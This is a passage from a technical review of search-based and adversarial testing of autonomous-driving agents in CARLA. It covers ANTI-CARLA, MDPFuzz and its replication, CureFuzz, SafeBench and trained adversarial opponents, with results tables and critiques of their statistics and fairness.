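These results are also good evidence that the tests were fair. The teacher got through 266 of 400 scenarios, and the retrained agent got through 333 of the other 400, so most of the crashes that AutoFuzz found must have been avoidable. The results are weaker evidence that retraining repaired the agent, because the held-out scenarios came from the same templates and searches as the training ones. The experiment also didn't test whether the agent had become worse at ordinary driving or whether a new search could break it again.

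### ANTI-CARLA: searching the weather and traffic

While AutoFuzz mostly searches for dangerous encounters between road users, *ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) searches for dangerous conditions, such as heavy rain at dusk in dense traffic. The framework sends the ego vehicle round a fixed track in Town03 or Town05. Ten waypoints define each track and divide it into five regions, so the conditions can change along the way. Each test, called a scene, lasts 30 to 60 seconds.

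In ANTI-CARLA, the tester describes the test in three specification files. The scene file specifies the town and track, the ranges for cloud, rain, time of day, pedestrians and traffic, and the infractions to record. The agent file lists the driving program's sensors and their positions. The sampler file specifies the search method. An interpreter fills in default values for anything left out and writes the files that run CARLA. ANTI-CARLA also generates a code skeleton that connects the agent to the simulator, so the tester can swap agents.

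The scene file also limits how much conditions can change from one scene to the next, which prevents a car from driving out of sunshine in one region into a downpour in the next. In the published example, weather values and traffic density can change by at most 2, and pedestrian density by at most 1.

These limits control changes over time but don't make every scene realistic. The example has no rule linking rain to cloud, and one published test case has light rain with only 10% cloud cover. Norden and colleagues avoided this in their OpenPilot tests by allowing rain only under heavy cloud.

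After each run, ANTI-CARLA adds up the infractions:

TS = Σ w_k × I_k

Here I_k records infractions of type *k*, such as collisions, running red lights or driving off the road, and w_k is the weight for that type. A higher test score TS means worse driving, and the search looks for conditions that raise it.

The default weights come from CARLA's benchmark, where they are multipliers, so a smaller number means a worse offence. If ANTI-CARLA sums them unchanged, running a stop sign (0.80) counts for more than hitting a pedestrian (0.50). ANTI-CARLA doesn't list the collision weights it used, but testers can set their own. The weights don't affect the failure rates below, because any collision, infraction or unfinished route makes a test a failure.

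### Random neighbourhood search and guided Bayesian optimisation

ANTI-CARLA has two search methods that learn from earlier runs. The same group had introduced both a few months before in *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022).

Random neighbourhood search (RNS) tries scenes at random until it finds a bad one, then looks around it:

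1. Draw a scene at random from the full ranges, simulate it and calculate its score.
2. If the score is below a threshold, return to step 1.
3. If it is above the threshold, draw another scene from a small box around the bad one. The limits on changes in weather and traffic set the size of the box.
4. Count the scenes so far that lie close to the bad one. Once there are enough, return to step 1. Otherwise, draw again from the box.

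In the original experiments, the search moved on after finding six neighbours. Requiring more neighbours makes the search examine each bad region more thoroughly but leaves fewer runs for finding new regions.

Guided Bayesian optimisation (GBO) fits a Gaussian process to all the results and uses the upper confidence bound to pick the next scene from those the limits allow. With β set to 30, each unit of standard deviation added about 5.5 to a scene's score, so the search strongly favoured conditions where the model's predictions were uncertain.

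Ramakrishna and colleagues compared the two methods with three that do not use earlier results. Random search draws every value independently, grid search works through regularly spaced combinations, and the Halton sequence spreads its points more evenly than random draws. Each method ran 250 scenes with an agent adapted from Learning by Cheating, to which they had added radar and automatic emergency braking. The last column is calculated from the other two.

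| Method | High-risk scenes | Total time | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66% | 323 minutes | 31 |
| Halton | 71% | 315 minutes | 34 |
| Grid | 56% | 309 minutes | 27 |
| RNS | 83% | 332 minutes | 38 |
| GBO | 92% | 897 minutes | 15 |

GBO found the highest share of high-risk scenes but only half as many per hour as random search. Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, so fitting ten times as many runs takes about a thousand times as long. GBO also started with results from the random sampler, information the other methods did not have.

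The risk score in this study added actual infractions to an estimate of collision hazard based on factors such as road type, rain and camera faults. A search could therefore raise the score by blurring a camera, even if the car drove perfectly, so a high-risk scene was not necessarily a failure. The agent committed few infractions in the high-risk scenes, partly because the emergency braking worked well, and RNS found more scenes with infractions than GBO did.

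### What ANTI-CARLA found

The ANTI-CARLA experiment used only random search and RNS, and ran 100 tests per method in each town. Both searches varied cloud, rain, time of day and traffic. The agent was again Learning by Cheating, this time without the extra radar and braking system. That agent had scored 100% on CARLA's original benchmark.

| Town | Method | Failed tests, out of 100 | Tests with a collision | Total time | Failures per hour |
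|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town03 | Random | 17 | 9 | 325 minutes | 3.1 |
| Town03 | RNS | 27 | 13 | 384 minutes | 4.2 |
| Town05 | Random | 13 | 7 | 140 minutes | 5.6 |
| Town05 | RNS | 21 | 10 | 176 minutes | 7.2 |

RNS found about 60% more failures than random search in the same number of tests, and about 30% more per hour, but the samples are small. The difference in failure rate is 10 percentage points in Town03, with a 95% margin of error of about ±11 points, and 8 points in Town05, with a margin of about ±10. Across both towns, random search found 30 failures in 200 tests and RNS found 48 in 200, a difference of 9 points with a margin of about ±8. RNS probably does help, but the ±8 margin is too narrow because the calculation assumes independent tests, and RNS runs many similar ones by design.

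The comparison is otherwise fairly even, since both methods use the same tracks and ranges. However, only RNS applies the limits on change, and it does so only when it searches around a bad scene.

The failures RNS found lay close together, which made their causes easier to guess. Most happened in heavy rain or at dusk. In Town03, many also happened near traffic lights and stop signs or around the tunnel, where the car hit a pillar in one run. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest adding lidar, which depends less on light, and training on more images from rain and dusk. A careful driver could avoid a tunnel pillar or stop at a red light in the rain, so many of these tests look fair. But the paper doesn't report who was to blame for collisions with other vehicles, and no second agent drove the failed scenes to show that they were solvable.

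The team also ran an early version of TransFuser on the 100 random Town05 tests. It failed 23 times, compared with 13 for Learning by Cheating. Most of its failures were timeouts, though, and it had far fewer collisions and other infractions. Learning by Cheating therefore ranks higher if a stalled car counts as much as a crash, but lower if only dangerous driving counts.

None of these percentages estimates how often the agent would fail on real roads. Suppose an agent fails in 40% of scenes with heavy rain and 10% of other scenes, and that it rains heavily 5% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 11.5%. A random sampler that draws rain evenly from 0 to 100 might put half its scenes in heavy rain, which would give a failure rate of 25%. A search that learns to put 80% of its tests in heavy rain would give 34%. Norden and colleagues corrected for this by weighting their scenarios, but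 ANTI-CARLA has no model of real weather and traffic, and it doesn't calculate how likely RNS was to choose each scene.

The choice of template affects the failure rate even more than the choice of sampler. Learning by Cheating failed in 13% of random tests on ANTI-CARLA's Town05 track and in about 80% of AutoFuzz's tests where it drove behind a slowing car.

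## Mutating starting positions: MDPFuzz and its replication

AutoFuzz and ANTI-CARLA start from a template or track that a person has prepared, while MDPFuzz starts from a town with 100 cars in it. It shifts all the cars slightly, runs the driving policy briefly, and keeps the promising arrangements to shift again. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) presented it in *MDPFuzz* as a test for any policy that makes a sequence of decisions, and tried it on two CARLA agents, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and two games. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, reran the original program, rebuilt it from scratch and concluded that its most elaborate part was unnecessary.

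### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing, the method that AutoFuzz applies to driving scenarios, comes from software testing. Suppose a program opens image files. A fuzzer starts with a few valid images, the seeds, then flips some bits in one of them and gives the result to the program. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file as evidence of a bug. If the program doesn't crash but runs a part of its code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds the file to its pool of seeds and may change it again later. As small changes build up, the pool moves toward inputs that nobody would have written by hand. Many fuzzers also give each seed an "energy", which sets how often they pick it.

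When fuzzing a driving policy, the input is the starting arrangement of the traffic, and a collision counts as a crash. Code coverage is a poor measure of novelty here, because a neural network runs much the same code on every input. Tests are also slow. In CARLA, MDPFuzz tested about one mutated starting arrangement every 12 seconds, so it has to choose its seeds carefully.

The "MDP" in MDPFuzz stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

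Pang and colleagues change only the initial state, because moving a car halfway through a run would make it jump between two frames, and a mistake that followed might never occur on a real road. They also count only collisions as failures, because a driving policy can recover from a brief wrong decision. To check this, they forced the RL agent to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames of ten-second drives. Changing one frame in 100 caused no collisions in 1,000 runs, and changing half the frames caused collisions in only 11.5% of runs.

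### The search loop

MDPFuzz treats the policy as a black box. It reads the states and rewards but not the network's weights. A full search has these steps:

1. For two hours, draw random starting arrangements to form the pool. Simulate each one and record its total reward, its sensitivity and how unusual the drive was.
2. Pick a seed from the pool, favouring those with high sensitivity.
3. Make small random changes to its starting state and check that the simulator accepts the result.
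4. Run the policy from the new start for a fixed number of frames.
5. If the policy crashes, save the start as a failure.
6. If it doesn't crash, add the start to the pool when the total reward is lower than the parent's or the drive is unlike earlier ones. Otherwise discard it.
7. Return to step 2 until 12 hours have passed.

The reward falls when the car speeds, runs a red light or makes little progress, so keeping low-reward starting positions leads the search toward bad driving. Starting positions that cause a crash never return to the pool, so the search mutates those that led to near misses or poor driving instead.

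Sensitivity measures how much a small change in the start alters the drive:

sensitivity(S₀) = |r − r_Δ| / ‖ΔS‖₂

Here r is the total reward from the start S₀, and r_Δ is the reward after a small random change ΔS. The denominator is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared components. The chance of picking seed *k* is its sensitivity E_k divided by the total for the pool:

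P(k) = E_k / Σ E_i

An invented pool of three seeds shows how this works:

| Seed | Reward | Reward after a change of size 0.5 | Sensitivity | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| B | 30 | 28 | 4 | 10% |
| C | 45 | 53 | 16 | 40% |

The policy drives worst from seed B, but MDPFuzz picks B least often because nearby starts lead to almost the same drive. MDPFuzz has a good chance of picking seed C, even though the small change improved the driving, because the formula ignores the direction of the change. Suppose MDPFuzz picks A and changes it again. The new start joins the pool if its reward is 44, but with a reward of 55 it joins only if the drive was unusual.

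The sensitivity measurement is noisy in CARLA because two runs from the same start can differ. If chance moves the reward by 3 points when the change to the start has size 0.5, the measured sensitivity is 6, which is higher than seed B's. MDPFuzz measures each seed only once, so it will sometimes favour a seed whose sensitivity looks high only by chance.

### Deciding whether a drive is new

MDPFuzz judges how novel a drive is using a statistical model of the states it has seen, which it updates as it runs. Evaluating a new drive takes 0.25 seconds, however large the pool is. Pang and colleagues found that the more obvious method, comparing the drive with every earlier one, took 54 seconds for a pool of 1,000 drives, several times longer than the simulation itself.

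The picture consists of two Gaussian mixture models, each a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions. One gives the density of single states, p(S_t), and the other gives the density of pairs of consecutive states, p(S_t, S_t+1). Because each state depends only on the one before it, these two are enough to give the density of a whole drive of M states:

p(drive) = p(S₀) × ∏ p(S_t, S_t+1) / p(S_t), for t = 0 to M − 2

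Each fraction is the density of the next state given the current one. A low result means few earlier drives were similar, and a drive with a density below 0.01 counts as new. In one example from the paper, a drive has a density of 0.008, so MDPFuzz keeps it and updates the two models. The drive's density then rises to 0.048, and similar drives no longer count as new.

The product of so many fractions tends to be very small or very large. A drive of 100 frames has 99 of them. If each were 0.9, their product would be about 0.00003. If each were 1.1, which is possible because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, it would be about 12,500. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most values were in practice close to either zero or infinity. The formula therefore works more like a yes-or-no test than a graded measure of novelty, and the exact threshold hardly matters.

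### What MDPFuzz found in CARLA

The MDPFuzz paper's reference list identifies the two CARLA agents. The RL agent is the one Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde published in 2020, which won the camera-only track of the CARLA challenge and took 57 days to train. The IL agent is Learning by Cheating, which AutoFuzz and ANTI-CARLA also tested.

Pang and colleagues ran each search three times for 12 hours, not counting the two hours of seeding. These are the averages:

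| Agent | Frames per run | Changed starts | Crashes | Crashes per 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 100 | 3,476.7 | 161.7 | 4.7 |
| IL | 200 | 3,166.7 | 88.0 | 2.8 |

Two hours of random seeding found only one crash for the RL agent. At that rate, random sampling would find about six in 12 hours, but one crash is too few to estimate a rate well. The true average could plausibly be as high as 5.6 crashes in two hours, or 33 in 12. The seeding phase also runs up to three simulations per start to measure sensitivity, so a plain random tester could cover up to three times as many starts in the same time. Together, these generous assumptions give about 100 crashes in 12 hours, which is still fewer than MDPFuzz found.

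Like AutoFuzz's totals, these figures count crashes, not underlying faults, so dozens of the 162 could be versions of the same mistake. Pang and colleagues did not run random testing for the full 12 hours. They mainly compared MDPFuzz with a version that ignored novelty and kept only the starts with lower rewards. That version found far fewer crashes on both agents, which they took as strong evidence for the density model.

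### Would stopping have prevented the crashes?

In CARLA, MDPFuzz changes the positions and angles of all 100 vehicles, including the ego vehicle. Pang and colleagues argue that the policy could have avoided every crash MDPFuzz found, for example by stopping, because CARLA rejects illegal starts, the ego vehicle begins at rest, and the environment guarantees that the other vehicles won't cause a crash.

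Starting at rest rules out the worst kind of unfair test, in which the car is already moving too fast to brake. But the argument also depends on how the other cars behave, and MDPFuzz moves those too. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre to their positions. A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. Unless something moves the cars back into their lanes, a single round of noise pushes about 40% of them over a lane edge. The errors add up, so after nine rounds the standard deviation is 3 metres.

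CARLA won't catch these cars because it checks for free space, not lanes. The program that drives them then has to recover from a crooked start, perhaps right beside a stationary ego vehicle. MDPFuzz counts any collision between the ego vehicle and another vehicle or a building, whoever caused it. Pang and colleagues state the guarantee about other traffic but report no test of it. They could have replayed all 162 starts from an average RL search with a dummy policy that never moves, which would have taken 27 minutes of simulated time. Any crash in that replay would not have been the policy's fault.

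Even if the guarantee holds, it proves only that the ego vehicle could avoid a crash, which it could do by staying parked. The policy must follow a route, so a fair starting position also needs a safe way forward along it.

In one crash that Pang and colleagues report, the RL agent accelerates from rest without steering and hits a fence after five seconds. They say that it failed to turn left or reverse. A start that may require reversing is unusual, and an agent trained on ordinary routes has probably seen few like it. But the agent had five seconds to brake. The crash is reasonable evidence that the agent doesn't stop for obstacles in unfamiliar places, but weak evidence about how it drives on a normal road.

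### Rerunning the original code

Mazouni and Gotlieb replicated MDPFuzz because they had found serious faults in its published code and other researchers had begun to build on it. The outright bugs were in the code for the two games. In one game, several agents must reach landmarks without colliding. The program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy, so the stored state changed as the simulation ran, and the pool filled with final states instead of starting states. The code for this game also calculated small changes for the sensitivity test but never applied them. In the other game, which simulates a two-legged walking robot, about one mutation in five changed nothing.

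The CARLA task had none of these bugs, but other discrepancies affected it:

- The code limited each fraction in the density formula to a maximum of 1, which the paper does not mention.
- It updated the density models with only part of each drive, the first state for one model and 10% of the states for the other.
- Its settings for the density models did not match those used in the paper. Pang and colleagues said they had changed them later for debugging.
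- It lacked the version without novelty guidance, so nobody could repeat the paper's main comparison in CARLA.

Mazouni and Gotlieb restored the original settings, fixed the bugs and added the missing version. They then ran each program three times, doubling the CARLA search to 24 hours because the simulations were slow. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found more faults than the version without novelty guidance, as the original paper had reported. In the other three tasks, the simpler version did better once the bugs were fixed.

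In CARLA, MDPFuzz found more faults than the simpler version despite running fewer tests. The simpler version was faster, completing in 16 hours as many tests as MDPFuzz did in 24, so the raw totals understate how well MDPFuzz did.

### Rebuilding it from scratch

Mazouni and Gotlieb then reimplemented the published algorithm, without the changes they had found only in the code. They added three more tasks and a random-testing baseline. This time the version without novelty guidance found 33% more faults in CARLA than MDPFuzz, and it found at least as many in each of the seven tasks.

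| | Original code, rerun | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in CARLA | 4 hours of seeding and 24 hours of search | 5,000 tests, including the seeding |
| Fractions in the density formula | Limited to 1 | No limit |
| Updates to the density models | Part of each drive | The whole drive |
| Runs in CARLA | 3 | 3 |
| Random baseline | No | Yes |
| More faults in CARLA | With novelty guidance | Without novelty guidance |

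The change of budget can't easily explain the reversal. A time limit favours the simpler version because it runs faster, yet that version lost under a time limit and won when both versions had the same number of tests.

The limit on the fractions is a more likely cause. It can lower a drive's density but never raise it, so with the same density models the original code would classify more drives as new and keep more of them. Perhaps a larger and more varied pool helped in CARLA. The results could also be due to chance, since each comes from three runs in a simulator whose traffic nobody can fully control. Mazouni and Gotlieb did not test the differences one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

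They did rule out a poor choice of settings as an explanation. They tried three values of the novelty threshold and 20 combinations of the other two settings, and none clearly improved the results. They advise against using the density model and recommend the simpler fuzzer. Their software package, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, includes both versions and random testing, so other researchers can make the same comparison on their own policies.

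Both fuzzers beat random testing in CARLA with the same number of tests. That comparison is fairer than any in the original paper, but the methods may not have faced the same constraints. If the random starts place cars properly in their lanes while repeated mutation pushes them out, the fuzzers can test strange starts that random testing never draws. Some of their advantage could then come from harder or less legal scenes. The replication did not run a second driving policy on the CARLA failures to see which were avoidable.

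Random testing also seemed to find a wider range of faults. When Mazouni and Gotlieb plotted the failures in two dimensions, those from random testing were scattered, while those from the fuzzers formed tight clusters. The plot is only a rough guide, because a CARLA start consists of 406 numbers and reducing these to two can distort the distances between starts. But the pattern fits how the methods work, since a fuzzer that keeps mutating a few good seeds will produce many variants of the same crash.

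### CureFuzz and a different measure of novelty

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, reused MDPFuzz's two CARLA agents and its mutation code but measured novelty in another way. Their program, CureFuzz, has two small neural networks. One has random weights that never change. The other learns to copy its output on each state that the search meets:

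novelty(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

T(s) is the output of the fixed network and P(s) is the copy's prediction. The copy predicts well on familiar kinds of state and badly on new ones, so a large error marks a state as unusual. CureFuzz averages the error over the whole drive and uses this average to decide which starts to keep. It also uses the average, along with the seed's reward and sensitivity, to choose which seed to change next.

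In 12 hours, CureFuzz found an average of 295 crashes by the RL agent and 181 by the IL agent, compared with 120 and 86 for MDPFuzz. Without its novelty measure, CureFuzz found only about 46 and 53.

This result may be compatible with the replication, in which novelty guidance didn't help, because the two experiments removed different things. Removing novelty from MDPFuzz changes only which starts join the pool and leaves a working method of choosing seeds, while removing it from CureFuzz also changes how seeds are chosen. CureFuzz without novelty guidance was a weak baseline, finding less than half as many RL crashes as MDPFuzz. The CureFuzz experiment did not include random testing.

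They also counted distinct crashes by dividing each dimension of the state space into bins and treating crashes in the same cell as one. The counts, and the gap between the two programs, depend heavily on the number of bins. With five bins per dimension, CureFuzz found 10 distinct crashes by the RL agent and MDPFuzz found 9. With 100, the totals were about 89 and 30.

### Six methods tested on Roach

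In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared random testing with five fuzzers on one version of the CARLA task. They couldn't get the agents from the earlier studies, so they tested Roach, the privileged RL agent from 2021. Each starting position consists of 66 numbers, including those for the weather, the two ends of the route and the positions of the cars, and the fuzzers can change 63 of them. In response to the replication, they used an updated version of MDPFuzz.

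Their rules fix both weaknesses in the argument about stopping. A run counts as a failure if Roach collides or doesn't reach its destination within 200 steps, so a policy that never moves would fail every time. A failure counts as valid only if CaRL, the stronger RL agent described earlier, completes the same scenario. CaRL fails 2.5% of random scenarios, so the check probably excludes a few that a better driver could have completed, but that is safer than blaming Roach for failing impossible ones.

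Each method ran five times for 12 hours. Kang and colleagues grouped the failed drives by similarity, and the last column gives the average number of groups.

| Method | Tests | Valid failures | Share of tests | Groups of failed drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz, updated | 1,909 | 291 | 15.2% | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 | 9.0% | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2,380 | 188 | 7.9% | 10.4 |
| Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 6.6% | 6.2 |
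| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 6.3% | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 | 3.8% | 8.4 |

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) introduces QDFuzz, which searches for failures that differ in how the policy behaves. G-Model uses a generative network to produce unusual starting positions, and SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous ones.

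MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many failures as random testing, but its results had a standard deviation of about 160 failures between runs. With five runs, the 95% margin on its lead of 134 failures is roughly ±200, so the CARLA results alone can't establish that MDPFuzz is better. Kang and colleagues also found it ahead in two simpler tasks, where its results were much steadier. Random testing varied by only about 7 failures between runs, so it would give a more predictable result to a tester with time for a single search.

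MDPFuzz's failures were also much alike. They fell into two groups on average, the fewest of any method, while those from random testing fell into about six. Kang and colleagues count two failures as different if either the start or the path of the car differs, so shifting one car's position slightly is enough to add another failure to the count. A developer looking for separate faults to repair might learn more from the 157 random failures than from MDPFuzz's 291.

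CureFuzz did slightly worse than random testing here, although it beat MDPFuzz by more than two to one in its own paper. The agent, the set of seeds and the definition of failure all differed between the two studies, and any of these could explain the weaker result. Kang and colleagues also suspect that CureFuzz discards seeds too quickly.

Retraining a CARLA agent on the failures would have taken more than a month, so the retraining experiment used the walking robot instead. After the robot trained on the failures QDFuzz had found, a new QDFuzz search found 41.5% fewer failures than before, but a new MDPFuzz search found 30.7% more. Anyone who retrains a driving agent on adversarial scenarios should therefore test it again with a different search method, because the improvement may appear only under the method that supplied the training data.

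## Adversarial traffic against reinforcement-learning agents: SafeBench and after

MDPFuzz changes the cars' starting positions but not their behaviour. In other methods, the tester uses reinforcement learning before the test to train a program to place or drive a nearby cyclist or car so that the ego vehicle crashes. The trained program can then produce new scenarios without a new search for each one.

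### Learning to Collide

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Collide*, trained a generator to place one cyclist at a CARLA junction where the ego vehicle turns. The generator receives the ego vehicle's route, the lanes and the target speed, which together make up the input *s*. It returns the cyclist's position (x, y), heading θ and trigger distance d, which is how close the ego vehicle must come before the cyclist sets off. It draws the numbers in order, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones:

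P(x, y, θ, d | s) = P(x | s) × P(y | s) × P(θ | s, x, y) × P(d | s, x, y, θ)

The order matters because a cyclist on the left of the road has to face right to cross the car's path. Each factor is a bell curve, and a small neural network sets its mean and width.

The reward for a scenario is

R = −(distance between car and cyclist) + 10 if they collide − 20 if the cyclist starts within 3 metres of the route

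The generator receives a reward of −4 if the cyclist misses the car by 4 metres, and 8 if the cyclist hits it with 2 metres between their centres. If the cyclist in that collision had started on the car's path, the reward would be −12, so the generator learns not to place cyclists in front of the car. The reward does not account for traffic rules or whether the car had time to stop.

The training method, REINFORCE, makes high-reward samples more likely. Training ran for up to 100 rounds of 16 simulations, on ten routes at target speeds of 20 to 50 km/h. On four new routes, the generator placed cyclists to the left of the junction for left turns and to the right for right turns.

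In 30 experiments per method, the trained generator caused collisions far more often than uniform random sampling. CARLA's hand-made settings worked only at certain target speeds. A version of the generator that drew the four numbers independently did slightly worse and took longer to train.

The collision rates don't account for the simulations used in training, which numbered up to 1,600. If random sampling caused a collision in only 5% of runs, it would produce about 80 collisions in 1,600 simulations. Training is therefore worthwhile mainly when a tester wants scenarios for many routes and speeds.

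The tested driver was also a simple controller that follows a fixed path, not a learned policy. It would probably hit most things that crossed its path at the right moment, so the experiment shows that the generator can time a crossing but not that it can find weaknesses in a driving policy.

### SafeBench's scenarios and generators

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *SafeBench*, put this generator and three others on one CARLA platform, with eight scenario types based on NHTSA's pre-crash typology:

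- **Straight obstacle:** a pedestrian or cyclist comes out, usually from behind something.
- **Turning obstacle:** the same happens while the ego vehicle turns at a junction.
- **Lane changing:** the ego vehicle must get past a slow car while another car drives in the next lane.
- **Vehicle passing:** an object blocks the lane, and the way round it leads through oncoming traffic.
- **Red-light running:** a crossing car ignores its light.
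- **Unprotected left turn:** a car comes straight on from the opposite direction.
- **Right turn:** a car crosses in front of the turning ego vehicle.
- **Crossing negotiation:** two cars meet at a junction without lights.

Each type has ten fixed routes, which differ in number of lanes, road layout and signs. Each generator made nine or ten scenarios per route, and together they made 3,140. Generators that needed an agent to train against used a stand-in for the agents in the final test. This surrogate was an RL agent trained with the SAC algorithm.

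The table gives the share of scenarios in which the surrogate crashed. The last column gives the share that passed a later filter.

| Generator | What it changes | Search method | Surrogate crashed | Passed the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Collide | Starting conditions | REINFORCE | 48.9% | 60.1% |
| AdvSim | Paths of other vehicles | Bayesian optimisation | 62.0% | 73.1% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | Parameters of rule-based scripts | Grid search | 67.0% | 85.5% |
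| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | Scenarios, under explicit constraints | Particle swarm | 73.4% | 82.1% |

Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidates around the search space, drawing each one toward the best results so far.

Grid search, which does not use results from earlier runs, beat two of the three methods that do. SafeBench has no random baseline, so this comparison is the closest it has to a test of whether the more sophisticated methods are worth the extra effort, and the result is discouraging.

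The scenario type often mattered more than the generator. In vehicle passing, all four generators made the surrogate agent crash in 90% to 93% of scenarios, so the situation was probably too hard for the agent. In red-light running, crash rates ranged from 41% to 100%. Learning to Collide caused crashes in only 14% of scenarios with turning obstacles, the situation it was first built for.

### A filter that uses the tested agents

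Xu and colleagues then ran every scenario with four agents and kept the 2,352 (75%) in which at least two agents crashed. This filter removes scenarios that exploit a quirk of the surrogate. The pass rate also measures transfer, meaning how well a scenario made against one agent works on others. The rule-based scripts transferred best.

Filtering also removed nearly all the differences between the generators. The surrogate's collision rates ranged from 49% to 73% before filtering and from 77% to 81% on the scenarios that remained.

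The final results include the same four agents whose crashes were used to choose the tests, which raises their collision rates. If every crash repeated exactly, this filter alone would guarantee an average collision rate of at least 50% across the four. Their rates therefore don't estimate how often they fail in these eight situations.

The filter doesn't check whether a crash was avoidable. A scenario in which no car could have stopped passes easily because it makes all four agents crash.

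### Agents, inputs and scores

The agents learned to drive in Town03 with four standard RL algorithms: DDPG, SAC, TD3 and PPO. The basic input consists of the four numbers described earlier with ChatScene. A second version adds seven numbers for the turn command and the directions of the car and its waypoints. A third adds a bird's-eye view image to the basic four numbers, and a fourth adds a front camera image to them instead.

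SafeBench grades each agent on ten measures *m*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 so that 1 is best, and adds them up with weights *w*:

overall score = Σ w_i × g(m_i)

Collisions have a weight of 0.495. Red lights, stop signs and distance driven off the road have 0.099 each. Route following, route completion and driving time have 0.05 each, and acceleration, turning rate and lane crossings have 0.02 each.

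An agent that crashes every time but is otherwise perfect scores about 0.5. A car that never moves and is never hit scores about 0.90, even with no credit for driving time, because route completion carries so little weight. That is higher than any trained agent scored in ordinary traffic. *FREA* points out that SafeBench's released code omits the three comfort measures, and the weights *FREA* takes from that code give route completion 0.3. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

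| Agent | Input | Collision rate, filtered scenarios | Score, ordinary traffic | Score, filtered scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Basic | 78.0% | 0.603 | 0.498 |
| SAC | Basic | 82.9% | 0.833 | 0.497 |
| TD3 | Basic | 78.3% | 0.830 | 0.518 |
| PPO | Basic | 60.3% | 0.819 | 0.622 |
| SAC | With directions | 67.6% | 0.752 | 0.569 |
| TD3 | With directions | 65.5% | 0.848 | 0.590 |
| PPO | With directions | 73.9% | 0.628 | 0.518 |
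| SAC | With view from above | 78.2% | 0.840 | 0.506 |
| PPO | With view from above | 41.6% | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| SAC | With camera | 82.9% | 0.812 | 0.504 |
| PPO | With camera | 60.0% | 0.613 | 0.589 |

The ordinary-traffic tests used the same routes, but CARLA's autopilot drove the other vehicles. Among the four basic agents, SAC came first in ordinary traffic and last in the filtered scenarios, while PPO rose from third to first. Xu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between driving well in ordinary traffic and surviving dangerous situations.

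The full table doesn't support a trade-off between scores in ordinary traffic and scores in the filtered scenarios. Their rank correlation across all eleven agents is about −0.02, so the two rankings are unrelated. TD3 with directions came first in ordinary traffic and third in the filtered scenarios. The practical advice still holds, because a good score in ordinary traffic does little to predict performance in dangerous situations.

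SAC may also have done poorly because the surrogate was itself a basic SAC agent, trained in the same way from a different random seed, so some scenarios exploited behavior specific to SAC. A surrogate trained with PPO might have given a different ranking.

### A trained driver as the opponent

SafeBench's generators fix the opponent's path or script before the run begins. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving Policies*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) instead trained an opponent that chooses its actions step by step from its own camera images. Their test places two victim cars, which are the agents under test, and one adversary at a single T-junction in Town03. All three use PPO and an 84-by-84-pixel camera image, and none has access to another's inputs or network.

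The victims first trained without the adversary for about 300,000 steps. The team then froze their networks and trained the adversary against one of them for about 58,000 steps. They compared two rewards for the adversary:

R_collision = progress + speed/10 + 5 × (collisions) + 0.05 × (driving off-road)

R_offroad = progress + speed/10 + 0.05 × (driving off-road)

The second reward gives nothing for a crash. The adversary learns to drive oddly through the junction, so the victims' cameras capture unfamiliar images.

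Finally, the victims trained for another 134,000 steps with the adversary present. The table gives the share of each test run that the first and second victims spent in each kind of error, averaged over 50 runs.

| Condition | Collision with a car | Collision with an object | Off the road or out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0% / 0% | 2% / 4% | 9% / 28% |
| Collision adversary | 19% / 10% | 0% / 15% | 16% / 38% |
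| Collision adversary, after retraining | 26% / 39% | 0% / 19% | 4% / 21% |
| Off-road adversary | 55% / 40% | 65% / 28% | 91% / 97% |
| Off-road adversary, after retraining | 8% / 7% | 0% / 6% | 4% / 17% |

The adversary that received no reward for crashing caused the most crashes. Retraining against it helped a great deal, but retraining against the collision adversary made collisions between cars more frequent. Sharif and Marijan explain that the victims could rarely recover from deliberate collisions, so they had little chance to learn to avoid them.

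The experiment can't show that a trained adversary is better than an ordinary third car, because the baseline had no third car. The victims had never encountered one in training either, so any car turning left across the junction might have confused them. Some of the improvement may also have come from the extra training. The second victim spent 28% of its time off course even without an adversary, which suggests that it hadn't finished learning to drive.

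### Ramming, and FREA's limit

An adversary rewarded for collisions can ram the ego vehicle in ways that no driving policy could avoid, so a higher collision rate can mean that the tests are worse.

FREA, introduced earlier, tries to limit the attack to states from which the ego vehicle can still stay safe. It first defines a danger value h for each moment: −1 if every other vehicle is more than 10 centimetres away, and 18 if one is closer. The feasibility value of a state is the lowest worst-case danger that any driving policy could achieve from there:

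V(s) = min over policies of max over time of h(s_t)

If V(s) is zero or less, the ego vehicle can avoid a collision from state s. The set of all such states is the vehicle's largest feasible region.

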